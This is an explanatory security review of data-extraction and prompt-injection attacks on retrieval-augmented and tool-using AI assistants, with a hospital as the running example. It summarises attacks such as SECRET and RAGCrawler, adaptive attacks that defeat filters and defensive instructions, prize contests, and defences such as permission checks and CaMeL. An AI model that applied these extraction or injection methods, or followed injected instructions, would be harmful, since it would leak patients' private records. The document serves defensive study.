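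Proportionate design is difficult because attackers adapt. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for adversaries changing their plans in response to safeguards. If a hospital protects its public assistant well and its staff assistant lightly, a fraudster has a reason to bribe a clerk or email a nurse. Securing the public assistant therefore makes the hospital's original assumptions about who would attack the staff assistant unrealistic.

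Herley accepts that defending against every attack is appropriate in what he calls high-assurance settings. He doesn't say whether a hospital is one, and the two sides would probably disagree about it. They might still agree on more than that suggests, because choosing which attackers to defend against is separate from testing whether a defence works. Under Common Criteria, the developer chooses a grade of attacker, and may consider cost when choosing. The evaluator then tests the product against everything an attacker of that grade could do.

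The choice of controls also depends on their cost. Constant monitoring by specialists is expensive, so a hospital has good reason to ask which attackers would make it necessary. Limiting the staff assistant's account to the patients a clinician is treating costs much less and works the same way against a bored clerk, a bribed clerk and a stranger's email, so proportionality gives little reason to leave it out. A hospital could reasonably decide that it can't afford to defend the assistant against a foreign intelligence service, but it would still need to test the access limit with questions from someone trying to get past it.

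## Experiments on extracting records through a chat interface

The break-even example used an invented rate of one record for every 100 questions the fraudster asked. Researchers have measured real rates by building RAG applications, filling them with public data and attacking them only through the chat interface. The best attacks get more than one record per question. In the main experiments, any user's question could retrieve any document, so the results apply to applications where only the model's behaviour and some filters protect the records.

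### Finding records and getting the model to copy them

An outsider using a chat interface has to steer retrieval and get the model to reproduce the retrieved text. Similar questions keep returning the same documents, so the attacker has to keep moving to subjects that lead to new ones. Even when retrieval returns a new document, the model may refuse to reproduce it or may answer the question in its own words.

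Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, measured the two tasks separately for six published attacks, with 200 queries for each attack. Coverage is the number of different passages an attack retrieved, as a share of the most that 200 queries could have retrieved. The trigger rate is the share of queries for which the model's reply contained more than half the wording of at least one retrieved passage. The share of passages that leaked was close to the product of the two:

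leakage ≈ coverage × trigger rate

For example, one attack on GPT-5.1 used a knowledge base of emails from the former energy company Enron, a standard public dataset. Its coverage was 85.7%, and its trigger rate, the share of queries that made the model copy text, was 99.0%. Multiplying the two gives 84.8%, close to the measured leakage of 83.2%. Another attack had the same coverage against DeepSeek-V3, but its trigger rate was only 0.2%, and leakage was 0.1%. A defence can therefore stop a leak by bringing either factor close to zero, but halving one of them leaves about half the leakage.

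### SECRET

*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SECRET, an attack that improves on earlier ones at both tasks. The attacker is an ordinary user who can send any text and read the reply. This user does not know the application's model, system prompt, retriever design or documents, and cannot change any of them. A visitor to the hospital's public assistant is in the same position.

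He et al. made two knowledge bases, each with 1,000 entries sampled at random from a public dataset. One held medical records, consisting of patients' questions to doctors and the replies, and the other held Enron emails. The retriever passed ten entries to the model for each query. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, each with and without a defensive instruction in the system prompt not to disclose the retrieved documents and to reject requests to repeat them.

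SECRET starts by finding a form of request that the target will comply with. One language model repeatedly proposes versions, and another scores the target's replies. This took fewer than 16 queries to the target on average. The attack then alternates between using unrelated text to reach a new part of the knowledge base and using variations on a record it has found to reach similar ones. A record counted as extracted only if the copy differed from the original by no more than about a tenth, measured in character edits. When the researchers ran SECRET on the same models without a knowledge base, it extracted nothing, so the records had not come from the models' memory of their training data.

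The query budget follows from the size of the knowledge base. If it holds |D| documents and each query retrieves k of them, an attacker needs at least |D|/k queries to see them all, which here is 1,000/10 = 100. He and colleagues reported the extraction rate after 100 queries and again after 300, and they call the second figure the maximum. The rates had largely levelled off by 300 queries, though an attacker who continued might still extract a little more.

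This table gives the share of medical records extracted after 300 queries, alongside the share for the best of five other attacks. Four of these come from earlier research, and He and colleagues adapted the fifth from a general method for overcoming refusals.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best other attack, no defensive instruction | 11.1% | 27.3% | 39.2% | 44.7% |
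| Best other attack, with the instruction | 0% | 16.4% | 0% | 17.8% |
| SECRET, no defensive instruction | 36.5% | 49.1% | 48.3% | 48.7% |
| SECRET, with the instruction | 34.0% | 48.1% | 45.7% | 49.4% |

The instruction worked well against the other attacks on the three commercial models. Of the fifteen pairings of attack and model, thirteen yielded nothing, one yielded 1.0%, and a role-play attack on Gemini yielded 16.4%. The instruction made almost no difference to SECRET. The model refused at most 1% of SECRET's queries under any of the four wordings that He and colleagues tried. A defensive instruction is easy to add and seems worth having because it stops people who reuse a published request, but it does little against someone prepared to use 16 queries to tune the request to the target.

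The paper's abstract reports a 0% success rate against Claude for every attack except SECRET, but its tables show that this holds only with the defensive instruction. Without it, Claude refused between 0% and 45.3% of the other attacks' queries about the medical records, and the best of these attacks extracted 11.1%. On the Enron emails, the best extracted 26.1%. Claude's training therefore gave some protection, but much less than the abstract suggests. Refusals are also a poor guide to leakage, since one attack extracted nothing even though Claude refused none of its queries.

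With the instruction in place, SECRET extracted between 189 and 297 medical records in its first 100 queries, depending on the model, and another 151 to 197 in the next 200. The yield fell from two or three records per query to one or slightly less. At the invented prices in the break-even example, the fraudster would recover the $500 preparation cost within the first 100 questions instead of after 16,700. However, these records are medical conversations, and a complete patient chart might sell for a very different price.

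The falling yield is mostly due to repeats. If every query returned ten records at random, the number of different records seen after Q queries would be about

|D| × (1 − e^(−kQ/|D|))

He et al. use this formula in their analysis of search strategies, and for their knowledge bases it gives 632 records after 100 queries and 950 after 300. In a separate test on GPT-4o mini, SECRET with only its random search extracted 208 records after 100 queries and 325 after 300. A retriever presumably returns some documents repeatedly and others rarely, which gives those it rarely returns some accidental protection. Adding the search for similar records raised the number extracted after 300 queries to 542. The tuned request mattered even more, because without it the model refused every query.

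### Four defences against six attacks

SECRET does not establish which defences work against which kinds of attack. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks under four defences, using medical conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and entries about Pokémon.

The attacks differ mainly in how they steer retrieval. RandomToken strings together random fragments of words, and RandomText has a language model write random sentences. RandomEmb builds text whose embedding matches that of a randomly chosen sentence from an outside source. DGEA also builds text, but aims for an embedding as far as possible from everything it has already extracted. CopyBreak alternates between exploring the knowledge base and continuing passages it has found. All five add a command to repeat the retrieved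 text. The sixth, IKEA, omits this command and asks ordinary questions about the knowledge base's subject, concentrating on the topics that produce answers.

The query-blocking defence uses a separate model to reject questions that appear to be extraction attempts. A similarity threshold makes the retriever discard documents that are not close enough in meaning to the question. A system block is a defensive instruction like the one He and colleagues tested. The summary defence tells the model to condense the retrieved documents to the information needed to answer the question.

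To measure retrieval, Qi and colleagues divided the number of different documents an attack retrieved by the total number retrieved, counting repeats. These are the average percentages over the four datasets:

| Attack | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 60.9 | 24.0 |
| RandomEmb | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| CopyBreak | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| IKEA | 24.5 | 31.3 |
| RandomToken | 20.3 | 11.2 |
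| RandomText | 11.7 | 6.0 |

DGEA, the strongest attack, lost more than half its score when the threshold was applied, while the attack that asks ordinary questions lost nothing. DGEA's artificial text is unlike anything a person would ask, so it isn't close in meaning to any document. On the medical data, the similarity between its queries and the documents they retrieved was mostly around 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. For IKEA and CopyBreak it was around 0.4, so a threshold of 0.3 falls between the two groups.

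IKEA probably didn't find more documents under the threshold, even though its score rose. If an attack retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 490 are distinct, it scores 24.5. If the threshold discards 800 documents, most of them repeats, and leaves 376 distinct ones among the remaining 1,200, the score rises to 31.3 even though the attacker has seen fewer documents. For the same reason, DGEA's drop from 60.9 to 24.0 may understate how much it lost.

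DGEA's undefended score also depends on the attacker using the same embedding model as the retriever, and an outsider usually doesn't know which model that is. The score dropped sharply when the models differed. Attacks of this kind can also score higher than 60.9. When Qi and colleagues changed RandomEmb so that each query also differed from earlier ones, it scored 71.8 without a defence and 36.8 with the threshold.

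A stricter threshold also blocks ordinary questions. At 0.5 or 0.7, the retrieval scores of nearly all the attacks fell close to zero, but the retriever's recall, the share of relevant documents it finds, dropped steeply between 0.3 and 0.7. A patient who describes her symptoms vaguely might not get the leaflet she needs because her wording differs too much from the hospital's. He and colleagues tried a threshold that removed about half of the relevant documents, and SECRET still extracted 24.6% of the medical records in 100 queries. The attack can search near records it has already found, which keeps its queries close to real documents.

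Query blocking and the system block worked against attacks that contain a command to repeat text. Neither did much against IKEA, whose queries contain nothing obvious for a filter to detect. The drawback for an attacker using IKEA is that the model answers in its own words. In a test on Vietnamese medical data, the wording of the model's replies overlapped with the retrieved text by 98.99% for DGEA and 1.98% for IKEA. This makes IKEA less useful to a competitor who wants to copy a company's documents, but a paraphrase reveals a patient's diagnosis just as well as the original text.

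Summarising documents reduces verbatim copying but can leave much of their meaning exposed. On the Vietnamese data, the summary defence cut DGEA's overlap from 98.99% to 12.88%, and on Chinese medical data from 53.35% to 20.81%. He and colleagues had another model summarise the documents before the main model saw them. SECRET then extracted nothing by their measure, which counts only near-exact copies, but the text it obtained was still very close in meaning to the originals, with a similarity of 0.911 where 1 is identical. That score does not show whether a name or a diagnosis survived, but it gives little reason to think that they had all gone. Summaries also made the application worse for honest users. A model acting as judge preferred the answers based on summaries in only 19.6% of comparisons. Results vary between studies. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity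 Game* (2026) reports that researchers in 2024 found that summarising halved extraction and that re-ranking the retrieved documents had almost no effect.

He et al. tested SECRET against two other filters. The first blocked replies that were too similar to the retrieved documents. SECRET got past it every time by having the model lightly disguise the text, which the attacker could then restore. The second, DataSentinel, detects prompt injection. It caught the requests that SECRET had tuned for two of the four models. But it also flagged 96.1% of a collection of complex, harmless prompts, so a hospital that used it would block many legitimate requests from its own staff.

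Qi and colleagues found that the most effective generation-stage defence they compared was rewriting the whole knowledge base in advance, so that the model has no original wording to copy. They tested it only on the two datasets about fiction because of the cost. They estimate that rewriting 112,000 medical conversations would cost about $217 and take more than ten days. A hospital could afford that once, but its records change every day, and clinicians need the original wording.

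### Newer models and ordinary questions

The models that SECRET attacked are now old, but a year or so of progress had not solved the problem when Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. On the Enron emails, the best attack obtained 83.2% of the most that 200 queries could have yielded from GPT-5.1, and 88.3% from Gemini 3 Flash. On a set of medical documents, the figures were 43.8% and 50.1%. These percentages are not comparable with SECRET's, which are shares of a whole knowledge base.

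Leakage may get worse as models improve. Models that scored higher on a test of following instructions also tended to leak more (correlation 0.578), possibly because a request to repeat text is itself an instruction. The correlation comes from a small number of models and does not prove a cause, but Qi and colleagues also found that the commercial models in their tests reproduced retrieved text more readily than small open ones when an attack told them to.

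The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of model. The attack that got 88.3% from Gemini 3 Flash got 6.8% from DeepSeek-V3 on the same emails, while a different attack got 64.4% from DeepSeek-V3. A hospital that tries one published attack on its assistant and sees it fail therefore has very little evidence that the assistant would resist others.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested defences. On a financial dataset with DeepSeek-V3, a filter that looked for suspicious intent in the question cut leakage from all six attacks to 2.0% or less. When the researchers disguised the request for the text as part of a harmless reasoning task, leakage rose to as much as 59.6%. Adding a filter on the output lowered the highest figure to 30.0%. The first test alone would have made the input filter look nearly perfect, though these results cover only one model and one dataset.

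*Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAGCrawler, an attack that uses only ordinary-looking questions. It maps the people, things and relationships mentioned in the answers so far, then asks about the gaps. For instance, if the answers have revealed how a support team fixed two software faults but not a third, it asks about the third. In tests on four datasets and four models, 1,000 queries retrieved an average of 66.8% of a 1,000-document knowledge base, compared with 46.1% for the IKEA attack.

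A detector that judged each question separately flagged only 1.07% of RAGCrawler's queries. The questions are suspicious only as a series, so a hospital would have to look at whole conversations, or several by the same person. A common safeguard, in which the application rewrites each question to clarify it and remove any hostile intent, backfired in the tests on one model. Average coverage rose from 69% to 74%, apparently because the clearer questions retrieved a wider range of documents.

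Yao and colleagues counted a document as covered if the retriever passed it to the model and the model did not refuse to answer, even though the answer might use only a sentence from the document or none of it. RAGCrawler's 66.8% coverage therefore represents much less stolen text than the same percentage would for SECRET. This kind of coverage matters most where a short answer is itself the secret, as it often is in medicine.

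These attacks require little capability from the attacker. Running RAGCrawler's own language model cost between $0.33 and $0.53 per dataset, and a small free model worked about as well. Zhang et al. and Qi et al. have published their code. Researchers needed specialist knowledge to invent these attacks, but someone with modest programming skills could probably run one.

### Query budgets at a working service

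None of these experiments included a rate limit, a person reading the logs or an operator who closed accounts, so the results show what an attacker can get if nobody intervenes. The researchers set the query budgets themselves to compare attacks fairly. Zhang and colleagues chose a budget of 200 queries partly because a larger number might alert an operator.

Visitors to the public assistant normally ask a handful of questions, so a hospital could notice 300 from one visitor and intervene. But an attacker could ask ten questions on each of 30 visits, and without accounts the hospital would have only weak clues, such as network addresses, that the visits were connected. On the staff assistant, every question is linked to a named user, which makes a series much easier to trace. The series is also easier to hide there, because a busy clinician might ask 300 questions during ordinary work.

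The effect of limiting the number of questions depends on the attack and the data. RAGCrawler needed 568 queries to retrieve 70% of the medical conversations, but 4,040 to retrieve the same share of a collection of COVID-19 research. The number of documents retrieved per question (k) also matters, although the two experiments that varied it seem to disagree because they set their query budgets differently. He and colleagues varied k from 5 to 20 and found that SECRET extracted roughly 30% each time, but they measured this after |D|/k queries, which is 200 when k is 5 and only 50 when k is 20. Yao and colleagues kept the budget at 1,000 queries, and coverage of the COVID-19 collection rose from about 28% when k was 5 to more than 60% when k was 20. Retrieving fewer documents slows down an attacker who has a limited number of questions, but it also gives the model less information for answering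 legitimate users' questions.

Real knowledge bases are far bigger than the ones in these two experiments. He and colleagues used 1,000 records, and the largest collection in Yao and colleagues' tests had 2,000 documents, while a hospital may have millions. If retrieval were random, 300 queries returning ten documents each would find about 950 different records out of 1,000, or about 2,955 out of 100,000. The share falls from 95% to 3%, so each patient is less likely to be affected, but the number of records stolen roughly triples because there are fewer repeats.

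It gives no such protection to a patient the attacker is already targeting. A man who wants his former wife's appointments can put her name in the question, and the retriever will look for the closest match. Most of the attacks here try to collect as many documents as possible, so the experiments do not measure how often a targeted search would succeed.

Another limitation is that the experiments used public datasets. The medical entries are exchanges with an online doctor, and models might be less likely to reveal a chart with a full name and date of birth. There is some evidence that deployed applications leak data too. He and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers extracted data from 25 customised versions of ChatGPT that were in use, with no more than two queries each.

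### Permission checks before retrieval

The defences so far try to recognise an attack or limit what the model repeats, but a permission check stops the retriever from finding documents the user may not read, whatever the question. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) lists the usual designs. Developers can label each document with the people allowed to read it and filter by those labels, keep a separate index for each group, or put a gateway in front of the database to check each request.

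*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG applications, includes one test of such a check. Budigi and Sirigiri had the database enforce permissions row by row, and leakage between customers who shared the system fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. If the 0.2% also came from 1,000 queries, the difference is only two leaks, which could be chance. The better reason to trust the check is that the model cannot repeat a document it never receives, however cleverly an attacker words the request.

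The check depends on accurate labels, though. The same survey reports that some defences that combine ordinary search with a graph of linked documents remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong. Inferring permissions from the text of a question is even weaker. One filter for confidential company documents found only 74.35% of what it should have when users did not name the project they were asking about. Hospital records have difficult cases of this kind, such as a letter about one patient filed under another, or a mother's history in her baby's chart.

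Document-level permissions may also be too coarse. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, warns that a model can combine harmless fragments from several documents into something sensitive. For example, a user allowed to see a clinic's timetable and a list of room bookings might get the model to work out who was being treated for what.

A permission check would almost completely change the results of these experiments for the hospital's public assistant. A visitor who had not confirmed her identity could extract only general leaflets, and one who had could also extract her own record. A fraudster would do better to attack the identity check than the model. A permission check would protect the staff assistant less if the assistant's permissions matched those of the staff, because a nurse may be entitled to read the records of everyone on her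 ward. SECRET could work on those records much as it did in the laboratory, whether the nurse ran it herself or someone else ran it with her stolen password.

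## Tests of defences against attackers who adapt

SECRET got past defensive instructions by tuning its request to each model. Anyone who uses it is an adaptive attacker, someone who studies a defence and changes the attack to get past it. Other researchers have attacked many more defences this way, mostly using prompt injection against assistants that can call tools. Their results give some idea of how much protection a defence keeps as an attacker's effort and skill increase, which a hospital can't learn from the rating methods.

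### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break twelve published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Each of the team's four methods repeats a loop of proposing a text, scoring the result and using the best attempts to write the next ones.

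The gradient method uses a model's internal numbers to find wording changes that bring the model closer to the output the attacker wants. It needs full access to the model, and the team considers it unreliable. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that go well. The search method has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries. The fourth method used human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for the winner.

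For each defence, the team chose the attack methods it expected to work best. Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content. Attacks on them succeeded 98% and 100% of the time, respectively. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions apart from data, failed in every case. DataSentinel, the injection detector that He and colleagues had tried against SECRET, did no better. The attacks switched the model to a different task, which it performed about as accurately as it would have without the defence.

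The team tested the other eight defences in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an assistant reads messages, calendars and web pages, and an attacker has hidden text in one of them. An attack succeeds if the assistant follows an instruction in the hidden text, such as to send an email. One of the eight, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to resist injection. This table shows how the other seven performed with two ordinary models. "Fixed" is the percentage of scenarios in which AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded, and "adaptive" is the percentage for the search method.

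| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

Spotlighting marks parts of the prompt so the model can tell the user's request from outside text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. The next four defences are filters. MELON runs the assistant a second time without the user's request to see whether it still makes the same tool calls.

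Spotlighting is the best-known case because its failure rate rose from about 1% under the fixed attack to above 95%. The 1% comes from a test on MetaSecAlign, a model that was itself trained to resist injection. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time, so the low starting figure came mostly from the training. The search attack succeeded 99% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference to either attack.

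GPT-5 Mini is an exception, as Spotlighting reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on it from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless conclude that defences of this kind add no robustness. Part of the drop could be chance, since the test used only 80 scenarios and results varied a lot between runs. They also expect that a larger search would break GPT-5 Mini too.

The attacks were quick. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110 for the two models in the table. But the attacker had advantages that a fraudster might not have. It could read the assistant's output after each attempt, and when it faced a filter it also saw the filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all.

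As a group, the contestants did better than the automated search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant broke each scenario, while the search broke 69%. Three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, but the other two did worse than the search. A contest therefore measures what a large crowd can do, which is much more than most of its members could do alone.

### Why fixed tests overstate protection

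A fixed test set is a list of attacks written before the defence is tested. Developers can train on these attacks, and a filter can learn to recognise their wording. A good score then shows that the defence stops people who copy published attacks, but attackers can write new ones. On GPT-5 Mini, for example, the fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time with every defence and with no defence, so the test could not show whether any defence helped.

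An attacker can do better than the fixed list without inside knowledge. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a few attempts and told it only how often each injection succeeded, not which defence was in place. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an assistant that used GPT-4o mini, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time. That is well below the 71% in the table, though the assistants used different models.

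Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the assistant to do whatever the document said. An attack in a referral letter is more likely to succeed if a clerk asks the staff assistant to "deal with" the letter than if the clerk asks for the date of the referral.

Repetition also helps the attacker. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

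1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, this gives a 63% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that attempts on one very small open model were close to independent. The attacker succeeded 86% of the time within three attempts and 99.6% within ten. Resending the same text instead of varying it still succeeded 93.6% of the time within ten attempts. Larger models probably behave more consistently, so an attacker would gain less from trying again.

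### Prize contests

Contests come closest to measuring attacker motivation, because many people compete for real money and choose how long to continue. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to attack a simulated email assistant. To succeed, an attacker's email had to reach the model, avoid detection and make the assistant send a particular email. Participants knew which defences they faced, and the organisers told them which stages each attempt had passed.

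Fewer than 1% of attempts in the main phase passed every stage. One reason is that avoiding detection made attacks weaker, since a forceful instruction is both more likely to work on the model and easier to notice. The assistant tried to send an email in response to about 19% of the attacks that the defences detected, but only 4% of those they missed.

At the hardest level, the attacker had to extract a profit forecast from somebody else's email. This table shows the percentage of teams that did so against GPT-4o mini. It also shows the average number of attempts that successful teams made before their first success, across all levels and both of the contest's models.

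| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| A second model acting as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All of them together | 17% | – |

TaskTracker checks for a change in a model's internal activity after the model reads outside text. The figures for average effort hide large differences between teams and leave out teams that gave up, so they understate the typical effort. In a second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody then succeeded against GPT-4o mini with all the defences in place. Abdelnabi and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

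The attacks still worked outside the contest. GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2% of the time on earlier tests of tool-using assistants, but it failed 22.8% of the time when the organisers replayed contest attacks.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a larger contest in spring 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and that over 62,000 attempts succeeded. One successful attacker posed as an ordinary user and got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Indirect injections worked far better than direct ones, with success rates of 29.8% and 7.8% respectively for breaches of confidentiality. The designer of the staff assistant, who assumes that the danger comes from what users type, therefore overlooks the more effective kind of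 attack.

Zou and colleagues also found that nearly all the assistants broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 queries. The queries were selected from attacks that had already succeeded in the contest, so the figure applies to an attacker who starts with a collection of effective attacks.

Gray Swan held another contest in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes, this time only for indirect injections that left no sign in the assistant's reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most real attackers, contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause.

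Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. However, the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. Contestants made 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 but broke it in only 13 of 37 scenarios.

Attackers varied widely in skill. Dziemian and colleagues identified five attack templates that worked in several scenarios with only small changes, and four of them each came from a single person. The most successful template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so one skilled person can supply attacks to many unskilled people. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also beat the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

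None of these contests shows what a larger reward would do, because nobody varied the prize while keeping everything else the same. Comparing the two Gray Swan contests doesn't help, because both offered about $86 per participant and participants in both made roughly 30 attempts a day. The rewards were also small, with prize money averaging about $3 per successful attack in the first contest and $5 in the second. An attacker who expects $20,000 for a minister's diagnosis has a much stronger motive than the average contestant, but also risks prosecution, which contestants do not.

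Gray Swan has continued the series. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes, in which people attack assistants as companies deploy them. The contest should be closer to the hospital's situation than testing a bare model in a simulation.

### Renting a stronger attacker

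By autumn 2026, attacks from the Gray Swan contests worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models less than 1% of the time. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked whether those models had become secure or whether the attackers were too weak. They built an attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes, could see one another's best attempts, and together had 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The goal was always to make the target model call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's request.

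This table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt.

| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon's defence appeared perfect until it faced an attacker as capable as itself. The defender's choice of model also mattered greatly. If a hospital had used Kimi K3, a capable open model, the model's own behaviour would have provided almost no protection.

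Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Gemini 4 Argon in 35% of scenarios when the attacker started each one without any known strategies, and in 5% when the attacker could reuse strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios. This fits Schechter and Smith's point that a thief gains from using one method on many victims.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' usual safety filters and other protections. They also deliberately used harmless goals, and a model might resist more if the hidden text asked for patient records. In a smaller test with Google's normal protections on, a different attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. The rise in attacker strength still matters because threat models usually treat capability as something a person has, and here it came from a model that anyone with access could use.

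### Controls outside the model

The most basic control outside the model is to check the user's permissions before retrieving data or using a tool. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe a booking assistant whose user tries to find out about a friend's reservations. The attempt fails if the assistant has only that user's own access to the calendar, and this limit doesn't reduce what honest users can do.

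Keeping public and private data in separate stores is a cruder version of this. The hospital could put its leaflets in one knowledge base and its patient records in another, and give the public assistant an account that can open only the first. Once a visitor has confirmed her identity, ordinary software would fetch only her record. A wrong label on one document could then do less damage, because patient records would be in the public store only if somebody had put them there by mistake.

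Permission checks don't stop a stranger from using a clinician's access by sending her a letter. The privilege-drop rule that David C recommends addresses this case. Software records who wrote each piece of text that the model has read, and before a tool call it works out what all of those people are allowed to do:

allowed actions = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Here each P is the set of actions that one author may take, and ∩ means the actions that the sets share. Suppose a nurse may read the records of everyone on her ward, and a stranger may read none. When the assistant has read only the nurse's question, it can look up those records. After it also reads a letter from the stranger, it can summarise the letter but can't look up a patient, because the stranger may not read any records. ChatEHR sessions draw on so much outside data that a strict version of the rule would interfere with a lot of ordinary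 work.

Another defence is to limit outgoing data. An assistant can leak information by sending an email, writing a web link that contains the information, or displaying an image from an attacker's server. The application can remove links and images from replies and allow email only to approved addresses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that restricting email to people within the organisation would prevent data from leaving, but an attacker could still use the assistant to send misleading messages to staff. They also warn that a reply can carry data in invisible characters, so the software should remove those too.

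### Design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that a general-purpose assistant is unlikely to be reliably secure with current models. They propose restricting what an assistant can do, so that untrusted text cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list |
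| Plan-then-execute | The model decides which tools to call before it reads outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about one document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, with no tools, reads outside text | Falsify the text that the second model returns |
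| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, and ordinary software runs it | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The application removes the user's question before the model writes its answer | Influence the search that the question started |

The public assistant could use the first pattern for appointments. The model would recognise that a visitor wants to know when her scan is, and ordinary software would then look up the date and display it. The sixth pattern would suit questions about leaflets. In the version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe for medicines, the model finds the relevant passages and the application shows only those. That makes the assistant less conversational, and a hostile user might still get it to leave out a passage, but every word shown comes from the leaflet.

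### CaMeL

CaMeL is the best-known example of the code-then-execute pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, proposed it in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that it combines the dual LLM pattern with labels on every piece of data. Suppose a nurse asks the staff assistant to send a summary of a patient's blood results to the GP who wrote a referral letter. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

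1. A planning model reads the nurse's request but not the letter. It writes a short program to find the GP's address in the letter, fetch the results, summarise them and send the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model, with no tools, reads the letter and returns the address. The interpreter stores the address with a label saying where it came from.
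4. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies a policy that the hospital's developers have written. The policy could allow blood results to go only to addresses in the hospital's directory of GPs.

A hidden instruction in the letter cannot add a step that fetches other patients' records, because the planning model never receives it. The instruction could still make the second model return the attacker's address, and then only the policy would stop the email. If the hospital had written a careless policy, the results would go to the attacker.

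The case for CaMeL's security rests mainly on this reasoning about its design. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their tests because their attack method was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where outside text had no influence on the plan. They suggest testing such systems on tasks where outside text does influence the plan. Ma and colleagues' ten defences included designs that restrict an assistant's actions, and some of these designs gave real protection against adaptive attacks.

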